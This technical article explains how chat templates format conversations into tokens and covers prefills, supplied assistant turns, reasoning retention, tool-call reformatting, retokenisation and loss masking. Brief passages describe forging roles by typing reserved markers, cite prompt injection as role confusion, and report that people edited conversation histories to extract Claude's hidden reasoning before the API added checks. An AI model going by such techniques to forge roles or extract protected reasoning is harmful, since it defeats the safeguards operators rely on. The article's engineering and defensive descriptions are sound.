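# Chat templates and prior assistant turns: how dialogue formatting determines what a language model treats as its own speech

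## From a list of messages to one sequence of tokens

A chat template is a short program that turns a conversation, stored as a list of messages, into the single sequence of tokens that a language model reads. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use a template or something equivalent. The user sees an exchange between two parties, but the model receives one continuous text, in which the template has marked the user's parts and the assistant's parts, and adds more text at the end. The model has no separate record of having produced any of the earlier text.

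A prior assistant turn is any earlier message that carries the assistant's label, whoever wrote it. Usually the model wrote it, but developers also write such turns to show a model the kind of answer they want, and researchers replay or rewrite them to see how a model behaves after a conversation it never had.

### Tokens and next-token prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each one a number, and the model receives only these numbers. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, part of the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization". A space is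 usually part of the same token as the text after it, so the same word can be one token at the start of a line and a different one mid-sentence.

The textbook's running example is the phrase "So long and thanks for". The model in the example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, software draws one of these words at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase, and runs the model again on the longer phrase. It produces a thousand-word answer by repeating these steps. If the first draw is "all", the most likely next word is "the", at 0.77, so the chance of getting "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

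A base model, which is trained on a very large body of text, can answer questions if its input looks like text that an answer would follow. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a line containing "Q:", a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and then "A:". The likely next word is "Charles", and after that "Darwin". The model can do this without being trained to hold a conversation, because its training text included lists of questions and answers, and the two labels are enough to make the continuation an answer.

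Developers make a chat model by training a base model further on conversations written in a fixed format. According to *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most openly available models and maintains the Transformers software library, a chat model still continues a sequence of tokens, just as a base model does. Hugging Face's older page, *Templates for Chat Models*, adds that these models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". If a chat model treats the assistant's text differently from other text, it learned to do so from the format.

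### From plain labels to reserved tokens

The first formats resembled "Q:" and "A:". Developers wrote "User:" before one party's text and "Assistant:" or "Bot:" before the other's. BlenderBot, an early chat model, used no labels and put only spaces between the turns. Users can type plain labels too, so a message that contains "Assistant:" looks like two messages.

Control tokens deal with this. They are vocabulary entries that mark structure instead of representing ordinary text. There are few of them. Qwen's documentation counts 151,646 tokens, of which 151,643 are built from text. The other three mark the end of a document, the start of a turn and the end of a turn. The two turn tokens come from ChatML (Chat Markup Language), which OpenAI made public in March 2023. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* explained that GPT models had traditionally taken unstructured text,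 while the new ones took "a sequence of messages together with metadata". It added that the model still received this input as tokens.

ChatML reserves special tokens only for the markers that open and close each message. Microsoft's *Chat Markup Language ChatML (Preview)*, which documents the format for a model now retired, lists the opening marker as token 100264 and the closing marker as 100265, both separate from the regular vocabulary. The role name "user" is an ordinary token, 882. If a tokenizer converted a typed marker into 100264, any user could forge a message, so Microsoft advises developers to block the markers in user input.

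Other developers made up their own formats, and for a while users could learn a model's format only from its documentation, if the documentation included it. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (October 2023) announced that the format would be distributed with the model, as a small program stored alongside the tokenizer. It called a wrong format "a silent error". The model performs worse but no exception appears, which makes the fault hard to trace. For each message, the one-line ChatML template writes the opening marker, the role name, a line break, the content, the closing marker and another line break.

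No common standard emerged. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but Zephyr's format puts a role marker before every message, while Mistral's puts markers only around the user's messages. In Mistral's format, the assistant's text has no opening label and is identified only by its position between the end of a user message and an end-of-sequence token.

The usual roles are system (instructions on how the model should behave), user, assistant, and tool (results from a program the model has called). How a role appears in the token sequence is a matter of convention, and formats differ even on whose turn contains the tool results. Qwen's format puts them inside a message labelled as the user's. *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting*, Google's documentation for its open Gemma models, puts them inside the model's own turn. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) defines a token's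 role by the tags that enclose it, and treats whether the model's internal activity follows those tags as a separate question.

### The formula, and one conversation in two formats

Call the messages $m_1, \dots, m_n$, where each one is a role together with some content. The template is a function $T$ that maps the list to a token sequence:

$$x = T(m_1, \dots, m_n)$$

The model then samples a reply $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_K$, with probability

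$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{K} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ means the tokens of the reply drawn so far. The formula extends the multiplication in the "all the" example to the end of the reply. The last token, $y_K$, is normally the closing marker, where the software stops the loop. The model's output thus determines when its message ends, but the application always sets the role that marks whose message it is, according to OpenAI's (2024) early specification of how its models should behave.

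A short conversation shows what $x$ looks like. A user asks for the capital of Australia, the assistant gives the wrong city, and the user asks whether that is right. Let START and END stand for ChatML's two reserved tokens and LINE for a line break. The whole sequence is:

> START user LINE What is the capital of Australia? END LINE START assistant LINE The capital of Australia is Sydney END LINE START user LINE Is that right? END LINE START assistant LINE

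The last three items are the generation prompt, the tokens that open a new assistant message. The model begins writing after them. They serve the same purpose as "A:" did for the base model.

Gemma 4 has its own pair of reserved tokens, here OPEN and CLOSE:

> OPEN user LINE What is the capital of Australia? CLOSE LINE OPEN model LINE The capital of Australia is Sydney CLOSE LINE OPEN user LINE Is that right? CLOSE LINE OPEN model

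The structure is the same, but the markers are different tokens and the assistant is called "model". Developers still write "assistant" in the message list, and the template converts it. Formats often differ in small details such as line breaks. Google's sample prompt stops at the word "model", whereas Hugging Face's ChatML template adds a line break after "assistant". Microsoft's sample prompts include a line break before the closing marker, which Qwen's version of ChatML omits. Formats also change within a model family. According to Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions*, Gemma 3 and earlier used a different pair of markers and had no system role, so developers put system instructions in the first user message.

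In this formula, the reply depends on the past only through $x$, so if two histories yield the same $x$, the model assigns the same probabilities to replies in both. It makes no difference whether the model sampled the sentence about Sydney, a developer typed it, or another company's model produced it. (Servers often store intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but in normal operation the tokens determine those results too, so they add no information.) The label that marks a turn as the model's own is part of $x$, and the model has no separate memory of speaking to check it against. If a model can tell its own sentences from planted ones, it has to do so from the text, for instance from wording it would have been unlikely to produce.

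### Which tokens make the sentence the assistant's

Now suppose the user had brought up Sydney. In one message, the user asks for the capital, puts the claim in quotation marks, and asks whether it is right. The two versions look like this in ChatML.

| Part of the sequence | Sentence as an assistant turn | Sentence quoted by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | START, user, LINE | the same |
| Question | What is the capital of Australia? | the same |
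| Before the sentence | END, LINE, START, assistant, LINE | a space and an opening quotation mark |
| The sentence | The capital of Australia is Sydney | the same |
| After the sentence | END, LINE, START, user, LINE | a closing quotation mark and a line break |
| Follow-up | Is that right? | the same |
| End | END, LINE, START, assistant, LINE | the same |

The six words of the false claim are the same tokens in both columns. The columns differ only in ten formatting tokens on one side and some punctuation on the other. In Microsoft's numbering, the five tokens just before the assistant's version are 100265, 198, 100264, 78191 and 198, where 198 is the line break and 78191 is the word "assistant".

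An even smaller change, to a single token, can determine whether a transcript attributes the wrong capital to the assistant or to the user. If the middle message in the first version changes role from assistant to user and all three messages otherwise stay the same, token 78191 becomes 882. In Gemma's format, the word "model" becomes "user". Any resulting difference in a model's behaviour, such as whether it defends the claim or apologises for it, comes from that token and what the model learned to associate with it in training.

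### Opening a message and continuing one

The last message in a conversation sent to the model is usually the user's, and in that case the template should add the tokens that open a new assistant message. In the Transformers library, developers do this by setting `add_generation_prompt=True`. Hugging Face warns that without those tokens, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. This is normal behavior, since more user text can be a likely continuation of user text. The setting has no effect in formats that have no marker before the assistant's text, such as the older Llama format.

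In the other case, the last message is an unfinished one from the assistant for the model to complete. Setting `continue_final_message=True` removes the tokens that would close the message, so the next token the model generates continues it. In Hugging Face's example, the assistant's answer is the start of a JSON record, cut off where a name belongs, so the model will almost certainly fill in the record.

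Suppose the final assistant message is "The capital of Australia is". With `continue_final_message`, the sequence stops after "is", and the next word will very likely be a city. With `add_generation_prompt`, the template closes the message as though it were complete and opens a second assistant message after it. The model may then start the sentence over or comment on the fragment. Either way, the format is unfamiliar to it, because most models do not support two assistant messages in a row. With neither setting, the sequence ends just after a closing marker, and the model has to generate the next header itself, which might well be the user's. Setting both makes the library return an error, since they contradict each other.

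The library's higher-level interface opens a new message by default, but if the last message in the list is from the assistant, it continues that message instead. This is convenient, but it will also continue, without warning, a finished assistant turn that was left last by accident.

Reasoning models work through a problem in a marked reasoning block before they answer. Text that a developer puts into the ordinary content of the final message closes this block before generation starts. To have the model continue inside its reasoning, the developer must fill the separate reasoning field and name that field in the setting.

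Mistakes at these boundaries have recognisable symptoms. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka lists models that echo the user, write both sides of the conversation, leak role markers into their answers or stop in the wrong place. The same mistakes can get into training data. A training example already contains the assistant's answer, so there is nothing left to open, and both Raschka and Hugging Face recommend leaving the generation prompt off. In a thread on Hugging Face's site titled *prompt template*, a user who had fine-tuned Gemma 4 for translation, with poor results, posted the output of the template for one source text and its finished German translation. The generation prompt was switched on, and after the translation the sequence opened yet another turn. If strings like that went into the training run, they were faulty examples, though that need not be why the translations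 were bad. (Which of the tokens in an example the model learns to predict is a separate setting, the loss mask.)

Doubled control tokens are harder to spot because the prompt looks almost the same on the screen. Many templates already insert the tokens that begin and end a sequence. If a developer renders the conversation to text and then tokenizes it separately, the tokenizer can add a second copy of each.

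### Who writes the history

The model retains nothing between turns, so it must receive the whole conversation each time. By default, the client (the program that calls the model) sends it. OpenAI's guide to conversation state describes each request as "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request. The request for the tenth answer therefore includes the previous nine questions and answers, or whatever the client has put in their place, along with the tenth question.

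Both companies can also store the conversation on their own servers. OpenAI does this through conversation objects or a reference to the previous response. Anthropic does it through message threads, a beta feature in which a thread expires five minutes after its last request. This changes only where the list of messages is stored. The model still receives the earlier messages as input, and OpenAI still bills for all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input.

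A client that holds the conversation history can also write the assistant's messages in it. Anthropic's guide says that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude", and its sample request includes one made up by the developer. The practice is old and mostly harmless. Microsoft's ChatML page recommends inventing a few exchanges as worked examples, and shows one in which a tax assistant tells someone to file by April 18th. Clients also drop old messages when a conversation outgrows the model's limit, and many templates remove earlier reasoning when they format the conversation. Raschka points out that if the client deletes an old assistant message but keeps the user's reply to it, the sequence is still valid in form, but the reply no longer answers anything.

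A supplied turn is assistant-labelled text that the current model did not generate in the current conversation. A prefill is a supplied turn that starts an unfinished assistant message, which the model has to continue. Anthropic likewise uses the term only for an assistant message that comes last in the list. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for the Latin for "ant" and gives three options. The request prefills the answer up to an opening bracket and allows one token of output, and the model returns "C". A prefill determines how the answer begins, whereas an earlier supplied turn can only influence it. This may be partly why prefills have become contentious enough for Anthropic's newer models to reject them.

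Researchers use the word less consistently. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) uses the narrow sense and tells the model under test that text may have been in its response field before it started generating. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the term to any text in the transcript that was inserted rather than generated by the model, and its test questions cover all of the model's previous turns. A result about one kind of insertion may not apply to the other, because in the first case the model continues the inserted text within the same message, while in the second the inserted message may have ended and the user may have replied before the model starts generating.

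The terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" come from reinforcement learning, where a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. For a language model, the policy is the distribution $p$ in the formula. On-policy text is text that the model generated in the current interaction, and off-policy text is text from anywhere else. The sentence about Sydney is on-policy if the model sampled it and off-policy if a developer typed it, although $x$ is the same in both cases. An answer that the model gave last week, pasted into today's conversation, is off-policy by this definition, although the model wrote all of it. When a model continues a prefill, the prefill is off-policy and the continuation is on-policy, although the prefill shifted the probabilities from which the model sampled the continuation.

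## What a template keeps, removes and rewrites in earlier assistant turns

In an ordinary chat, the history that a model receives usually contains its earlier answers word for word, but other text it generated may be missing or slightly different. Templates remove old reasoning, servers turn tool calls into data and back into text, and programs that run long tasks replace stretches of conversation with summaries. The user seldom notices, because the answers on the screen stay the same.

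### Reasoning blocks

Reasoning can be much longer than the answer it leads to, and a model can only read a limited number of tokens at once (its context window). Removing old reasoning used to be a sensible way to save space, according to Prime Intellect's *renderers* (2026), which announces a software library for formatting conversations. Templates differ in which reasoning they treat as old.

The template for Qwen3, which Alibaba released in April 2025, keeps the reasoning in every assistant message after the last user message and deletes it from every earlier one. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template finds the last user message by searching backwards through the message list. It has to skip tool results because Qwen's format labels those as user messages too.

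Suppose a user asks for the weather in two cities. The model reasons, looks up the first city, reasons again, looks up the second, reasons a third time and answers. No new user message arrives while it works, so the template keeps all its earlier reasoning available at each step. When the user then asks about tomorrow, the boundary moves to the new question and the template removes all three reasoning blocks. It keeps the two lookups, their results and the answer.

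This works badly when software writes messages under the user's label. A harness is the program that runs a model as an agent, passing its tool calls to other software and returning the results. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes Terminus-2, a harness that sends terminal output as user messages, and others that send notes such as "Parse failed". Each such message moves the boundary, so the model can lose its plan in the middle of a task even though no person has written anything.

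OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss models use a format called Harmony, in which each assistant message has a channel as well as a role. Reasoning goes in the "analysis" channel, answers for the user in "final", and most tool calls in "commentary". In an example from OpenAI, a user asks what 2 + 2 is. The model generates an analysis message, with a note that this is simple arithmetic, and then a final message with the answer. When the user then asks about 9 / 2, the developer should remove the analysis message from the history and keep the final one. The developer should also replace the token at the end of the final message, which marks the whole response as complete, with an ordinary end-of-message token.

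Tool calls are the exception, since gpt-oss can make them partway through its reasoning. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers to keep all analysis messages since the previous final message until the model produces its next final message. Developers should then drop the analysis, but the function calls can stay. In later turns, the model may therefore see its earlier function calls without the reasoning that led to them.

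Fine-tuning can follow the same pattern. According to *Chat Template Description*, the training toolkit XTuner deletes the reasoning from every assistant message except the last when it formats conversations for gpt-oss. The model then learns from histories that look like the ones it will receive in use, provided that the software serving it follows the format. In *Errors in chat template compared to spec*, a user reported that even the template distributed with gpt-oss differed from OpenAI's published specification, mostly in how it handled tool calls.

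### Newer models keep more

Several model developers have since moved towards keeping old reasoning. Qwen3.6 still removes it by default, but a new setting, `preserve_thinking`, retains it (AI Beat, 2026). For GPT-5.5, OpenAI recommends that API users either refer to the previous response stored on its servers or pass the relevant output items back.

Anthropic's *Thinking* requires developers to send everything back unchanged while a model is using tools, because the calls and results all belong to one unfinished assistant turn, and recommends doing the same across turns. The API (the interface through which developers call the model) then filters the reasoning blocks. For Opus models since 4.5, Sonnet models since 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and all Fable and Mythos models, it keeps the reasoning from every earlier turn. For older models, it keeps only the reasoning from the turn in progress.

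The developer never sees the full reasoning. The API returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field, with the original text in an encrypted signature attached to the block. When the developer sends the block back, the server restores the original text, so Claude may reread something closer to what it generated than the transcript the developer sees.

With the newest Claude models, the API also checks whether anything before each reasoning block has changed. If a developer has edited the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message, the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen this option, drops the affected reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that people had edited conversations to make Claude print its hidden reasoning, which they could use to train other models. The check applies to all accounts using Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and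 to accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several other models. Dropping blocks can significantly increase the number of output tokens, so Anthropic recommends it only as a stopgap.

Changing models partway through a conversation can also remove reasoning, so two models can receive different histories from the same stored conversation. For example, the API omits Fable 5.1's reasoning blocks when a conversation switches to Opus 5.5, which cannot read them, but keeps Opus 5.5's blocks when a conversation switches to Fable 5.1.

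MiniMax (2025), a Chinese developer, measured what its M2 model gained from keeping earlier reasoning:

| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |
| Tau^2 (customer service with tools) | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant tasks) | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
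| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |

MiniMax does not give the number of runs, so the difference on SWE-Bench Verified could be noise. The 23-point difference on Tau^2 is much harder to explain that way. But MiniMax says M2 works best when its reasoning is passed back, so some of the loss may come from an unfamiliar format rather than from missing information. MiniMax also complains that a widely used API format has no way to pass reasoning back, and that many applications leave it out even where they could send it. In either case the reasoning never reaches the template, so the template cannot keep it.

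OpenAI found a smaller gain for GPT-5. A Tau benchmark score rose from 73.9% to 78.2% when developers switched to a newer API and passed earlier reasoning back, according to The Decoder's account of the company's prompting guide. The switch was meant to preserve the reasoning, but it changed the API as well as the history. Hugging Face suggests that pruning stops stale reasoning from affecting new tasks, and Anthropic says that keeping the blocks does no harm, but neither gives measurements. On this evidence I'd keep reasoning during tool use, where both measurements showed a gain, but the case for keeping it after the task is finished is weaker.

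### Tool calls

A model calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format, often JSON, a common notation for structured data. The server parses the text into an object with named fields so that other software can run the tool. At the next step, the template has to turn this object back into text, but the object does not preserve the original spacing.

In an example from LMSYS, a model asks for a list of files and writes the call compactly:

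`{"name":"bash","arguments":{"cmd":"ls"}}`

The template's JSON converter puts a space after each colon and comma:

`{"name": "bash", "arguments": {"cmd": "ls"}}`

The four added spaces change the tokens but not the meaning of the call. Reordering the fields is a slightly bigger change. If the model generated the arguments before the tool name and the template puts the name first, the arguments in the model's context now follow a name that had not been written when it generated them.

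Prime Intellect found that the values of tool-call arguments can also change. A model wrote `false`, the parser stored it as a Python boolean, and the template wrote it back as `False`. Empty parameters can disappear. Some older templates converted arguments to JSON even when they were already JSON text, which could escape every quotation mark a second time. Qwen3's template avoids this by copying text unchanged and converting only objects, so the spacing inside the arguments survives if the server stored them as text but may change if it stored them as an object.

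Four extra spaces probably make little difference in an ordinary conversation, but repairs to tool calls can matter more. *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, warns that some parsers correct faulty JSON. The model then rereads a valid call where it had written a broken one, and training can't correct the mistake because it is no longer in the data. Prime Intellect found a similar problem in the coding harness opencode, which can change a call to `Bash` into a call to `bash` before the template receives it.

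### Retokenisation

Tokens can change even if every character stays the same. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but a model generates one token at a time and may produce that text from a different sequence of tokens. LMSYS gives the example of an imaginary vocabulary where "Hel" is token 3, "lo" is token 7 and "Hello" is token 4. If the model generates 3 and then 7, the tokens decode to "Hello", which the tokenizer then encodes as 4.

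In a made-up example, suppose the model gives "Hello" a probability of 0.60 as its first token and "Hel" 0.02, and gives "lo" 0.90 after "Hel". If it produces "Hel" and then "lo", the probability of that sequence is 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018. After retokenisation, the history contains the single token "Hello", which had a probability of 0.60, but the user sees the same text.

The difference matters in reinforcement learning, where a program scores the model's attempt at a task and the trainer adjusts the probabilities of the tokens that the model sampled. If the attempt above earned a high score, the trainer should make "Hel" and then "lo" more likely. A trainer that works from stored text makes "Hello" more likely instead, and it has two recorded probabilities for that one token. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training runs in which the loss spikes occasionally, until the run fails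 because two arrays have different lengths.

The mismatch also affects later tokens, because their probabilities depend on everything before them. The update is then off-policy even if the trainer and server have identical copies of the model. Trainers often correct for off-policy data by reweighting each token according to its probability under the two policies, but vLLM points out that this cannot work if the tokens do not match. vLLM offers the mismatch only as a possible explanation for unstable training and does not measure how much harm it does.

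The usual remedy is called token-in, token-out. The software keeps the sampled tokens and never encodes them again. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input at the $k$-th call to the model, $y^{(k)}$ the tokens it generates, and $c^{(k+1)}$ the tokens of any new messages together with the next generation prompt. The rule is

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} \oplus y^{(k)} \oplus c^{(k+1)}$$

where $\oplus$ joins sequences end to end. The software still decodes a tool call in order to run it, but discards the decoded copy afterwards. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return token numbers along with the text for this purpose.

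The rule also saves computation, because the trainer can process a whole task as one sequence if the rule holds. If every call breaks it, the trainer needs a separate sequence for each call, and each sequence repeats all the earlier calls. For five calls of equal length, that means 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 units of work instead of 5, or three times as much. For $n$ calls the ratio is $(n+1)/2$, so a programming task with 40 calls would take about 20 times as much.

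Hugging Face produces $c^{(k+1)}$ by formatting a dummy conversation with and without the new tool result and taking the difference. This works only if adding the result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 model families Hugging Face tested. The exception was Qwen3, whose template puts an empty reasoning block in the last assistant message if there is no reasoning to show, and removes the block once a tool result follows. Changing one line of the template fixes this.

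Prime Intellect considers the dummy method too fragile and writes separate code for each model family. Some templates returned errors on its dummy conversations, and replies that hit the length limit lacked the closing token its method relied on. Hugging Face answers that an incomplete reply ends the attempt, so nothing needs to be added after it. But Hugging Face's test covers only tool results, and harnesses may also add user messages.

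LMSYS found smaller gaps even where the method works. Qwen3 stops generating at the closing marker, but its template adds a line break after that marker, so the training software has to insert it. In Hugging Face's example, which uses Qwen2.5, the added tokens begin with the next opening marker, so joining them directly to the sampled reply would leave out the line break. The model would train on the tokens it had processed, but their format would differ slightly from the template's usual output.

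### Defaults, whitespace and summaries

Templates can also add text that isn't in the message list. Hugging Face's article on reinforcement learning shows the tokens for a question about 2 + 2 and the answer "4." The first 21 of the 40 tokens are a system message that the example didn't supply. This message is Qwen2.5's default, which introduces the model as Qwen, a helpful assistant made by Alibaba Cloud. Qwen3 has no such default.

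A template can also add text to the assistant's own message. When a developer turns off Qwen3's reasoning, the template starts the reply with an empty reasoning block, and the model continues as if its reasoning were already finished. The empty block is a prefill, even though the developer only changed a setting.

Templates often change whitespace at the edges of messages and reasoning blocks by trimming or adding line breaks. LMSYS considers some mismatches in assistant text unavoidable, and its checking tool only logs them. The tool treats mismatches in control tokens or non-assistant text as bugs.

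Summaries replace far more of the conversation. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex condense dozens of turns into a short text when a conversation approaches the context limit. For clients that do this themselves, Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* suggests replacing the whole history with one summary message and the new user message, so no earlier reasoning carries over. Under its sample instructions, the model should keep the user's statements close to their original wording and condense its own explanations much further, so the assistant's side loses the most detail.

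For reinforcement learning, a summary breaks the rule in the formula however carefully the software handles tokens. Hugging Face handles this by treating everything up to the last rewrite as the prompt and training only on what the model generated afterwards. In a long task with regular summaries, that may leave only a few hundred tokens to train on, out of tens of thousands.

### One conversation, generated and reread

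Suppose a user asks Qwen3 for 17 × 23. The model calls a calculator, which returns 391, and then answers. The user then asks why it used a calculator. The table assumes that the client sends back all the reasoning, and that the server stores the tool call as an object and reformats the history each time. END and LINE stand for the closing marker and a line break, as before.

| What the model generated | Reread after the tool result | Reread after the second question |
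|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: "I should calculate this exactly." | the same text | removed |
| `{"name":"calculator","arguments":{"expr":"17*23"}}` | `{"name": "calculator", "arguments": {"expr": "17*23"}}` | the version with spaces |
| END after the call | END, LINE | END, LINE |
| Reasoning: "The result is 391." | not yet generated | removed |
| "17 × 23 is 391." | not yet generated | the same text, perhaps in different tokens |
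| END after the answer | not yet generated | END, LINE |

The user has asked about the model's reasoning, the only thing the template removed. The model's input still contains the calculator call and its result, but the model has to infer the reason for the call from them, much as another reader of the transcript would. The reasoning would also be missing with gpt-oss. Claude Opus 5.5 would still have both reasoning blocks in its input if the client had sent them back unchanged.

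## What training attaches to the assistant label

A base model has no particular way of writing after the tokens that open an assistant message. Developers teach it one by training it on example conversations in which helpful, polite answers always follow those tokens.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make tokens in the example conversations more likely. A rule called the loss mask selects which tokens to make more likely, normally only the assistant's.

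### The masked loss on one conversation

For a formatted conversation $x_1, \dots, x_T$, let $m_t$ be 1 if token $t$ is part of the assistant's text and 0 otherwise. Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

An unmasked token adds almost nothing to the training loss if the model gave it a high probability, and more as that probability falls. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the assistant answers "Canberra", counted here as one token. START, END and LINE again stand for ChatML's two markers and a line break, and the probabilities are invented.

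| Tokens | $m_t$ | Probability | Added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| START, user, LINE | 0 | any | 0 |
| What is the capital of Australia? | 0 | any | 0 |
| END, LINE, START, assistant, LINE | 0 | any | 0 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| END | 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The loss is 2.30. If training raises the two probabilities to 0.80 and 0.90, it falls to 0.33. The question adds nothing to the sum, but it is still part of the input $x_{<t}$ when the model predicts "Canberra". Without the mask, the question could easily add more to the loss than the answer does. If the model gave "What" a probability of 0.05, that word alone would add 3.00.

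The assistant header also has a mask of 0, but it is part of the context in which training makes "Canberra" more likely. After many thousands of examples, the model associates the header with a certain kind of text. Reinforcement learning strengthens the association, because the model samples nearly all its tokens in assistant messages.

The model predicts each token at the position of the token before it. It therefore predicts "Canberra" from its internal activity at the line break that ends the assistant header. The activity at this position also matters for refusals.

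Setting the loss on the prompt to zero is the most common choice, according to *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025), which reports on 525 models trained with different weights on prompt and response tokens. Other developers weight all tokens equally or give the prompt a small weight. The choice can make little difference. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.7 on average with the prompt masked and 39.4 without the mask.

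The assistant label probably doesn't get its character from the loss mask, which removes direct training on writing user turns. A model trained without the mask also learns how users write, but it learns this after the user header, and it still learns to produce assistant text after the assistant header.

### Generation markers and misplaced masks

To build the mask, the training software has to identify which tokens came from the assistant. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, does this using two keywords in the template, `generation` and `endgeneration`, which enclose the assistant's output. (These keywords are unrelated to the generation prompt.) Most templates lack them, so TRL automatically substitutes Hugging Face's corrected versions for Qwen, Llama, gpt-oss and other common model families. Developers who use other models have to edit the template themselves.

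The corrected Gemma template leaves the header outside the keywords because the model never has to write it. The LFM2 template includes the closing marker so that the model learns to stop. If a developer leaves this marker out of the mask, fine-tuning does not teach the model to end its message, and it may continue into an invented user turn. Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* warns of a related mistake with some Qwen base models, whose replies may not end properly unless the developer sets ChatML's closing marker as the end token.

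If the loss mask includes the user's messages, the model learns to write those too. With ordinary conversation data, TRL includes them unless the developer sets `assistant_only_loss=True`. A mask that excludes everything leaves the model with nothing to learn from the example. A reply in the forum thread *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True* lists several possible problems, including missing keywords and a length limit that cuts off the assistant's answer.

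A mask that works as designed can also train a model on mistakes. For example, a developer who wants a model to admit mistakes might write a conversation in which the assistant gives a wrong answer, the user questions it, and the assistant corrects itself. The assistant-only mask includes both answers in the loss, so the model learns to make the mistake as well as to apologise for it. The developer can avoid this by storing everything before the correction as a prompt, which TRL leaves out of the loss by default.

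As a side effect, Hugging Face's corrected Qwen3 template keeps the reasoning in every assistant message, whereas Qwen's template removes it from earlier turns. A model fine-tuned with the corrected template is therefore trained on histories that contain more reasoning than those it receives in deployment, unless the developer deploys the same template.

### Self-description with and without the template

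If training ties a character to the template, removing the template should weaken that character. Maczan (2026) tested this in *As a Language Model* on what models write about themselves.

The experiment used eight pairs of base and instruct models (an instruct model is a base model trained further to follow instructions) from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Each base model received the prompts as plain text, and each instruct model received them both as plain text and in its chat template. The prompts were of four kinds, with ten of each: invitations to self-description, unusual questions, requests to write anything at all, and ordinary factual questions. Each model answered every prompt ten times in each format it received, which gave 9,600 answers in total.

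Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each answer contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" or experiential language such as "I feel". It also scored self-reference from 0 to 2. Maczan labelled 87 answers by hand and found perfect agreement on disclaimers and close agreement on self-reference, but gives no such figure for experiential language. These are the averages for the prompts that invited self-description:

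| | Base model | Instruct model, plain text | Instruct model, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Experiential language | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Self-reference (0 to 2) | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Of the 41-point difference in disclaimers between the first and last columns, 24 points came with the instruct model's weights and 17 with the template. Maczan did not run base models with the template, so it is unclear whether the two effects are additive.

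Experiential language, by contrast, was more common in the instruct models than in the base models when both received plain text, and it almost vanished with the template. In all eight instruct models, the template raised disclaimers and lowered experiential language. Without the template, though, a model may continue a prompt instead of answering it, so some of the 15% could be fiction or verse. When Maczan asked Gemma 2 9B what it feels like to be itself, the model described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without the template but said it had no feelings with it.

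The template also made models refer to themselves without being asked. Self-reference rose from 0.09 to 0.63 on open-ended prompts but stayed near zero on factual questions.

Maczan then looked for an internal representation of the disclaimers in three of the models. At each layer, a model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Maczan averaged the activations over text with disclaimers and subtracted the average over text without them, which gave a direction in activation space. Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes is called steering. Maczan steered at a middle layer with a multiple of 2. The table gives the disclaimer rates.

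| Model | Plain text | Plain text, direction added | Template | Template, direction added | Template, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% | 70% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% | 90% | 65% |

Adding the direction on plain text brought Llama and Gemma almost exactly to their rates with the template, and took Qwen above its rate. This is suggestive, but how closely the rates match depends on the multiplier. A multiplier of 1 had almost no effect, and at 3, 15% of the answers were broken text. Maczan did not trace how the template produces disclaimers, so the template may or may not work through this direction.

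As a control, Maczan added random directions of the same length. They made little difference in Llama and Gemma, but in Qwen a random direction lowered disclaimers by 25 points, and Maczan has no explanation for this. Subtracting the real direction in Qwen lowered disclaimers by only 10 points, so that result shows very little. The 30-point rise from adding the real direction is better evidence, because the random direction lowered disclaimers.

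Experiential language has its own direction, which is only weakly aligned with the direction for disclaimers. Reducing disclaimers left experiential language mostly unchanged, so the disclaimers don't seem to be suppressing "I feel" statements.

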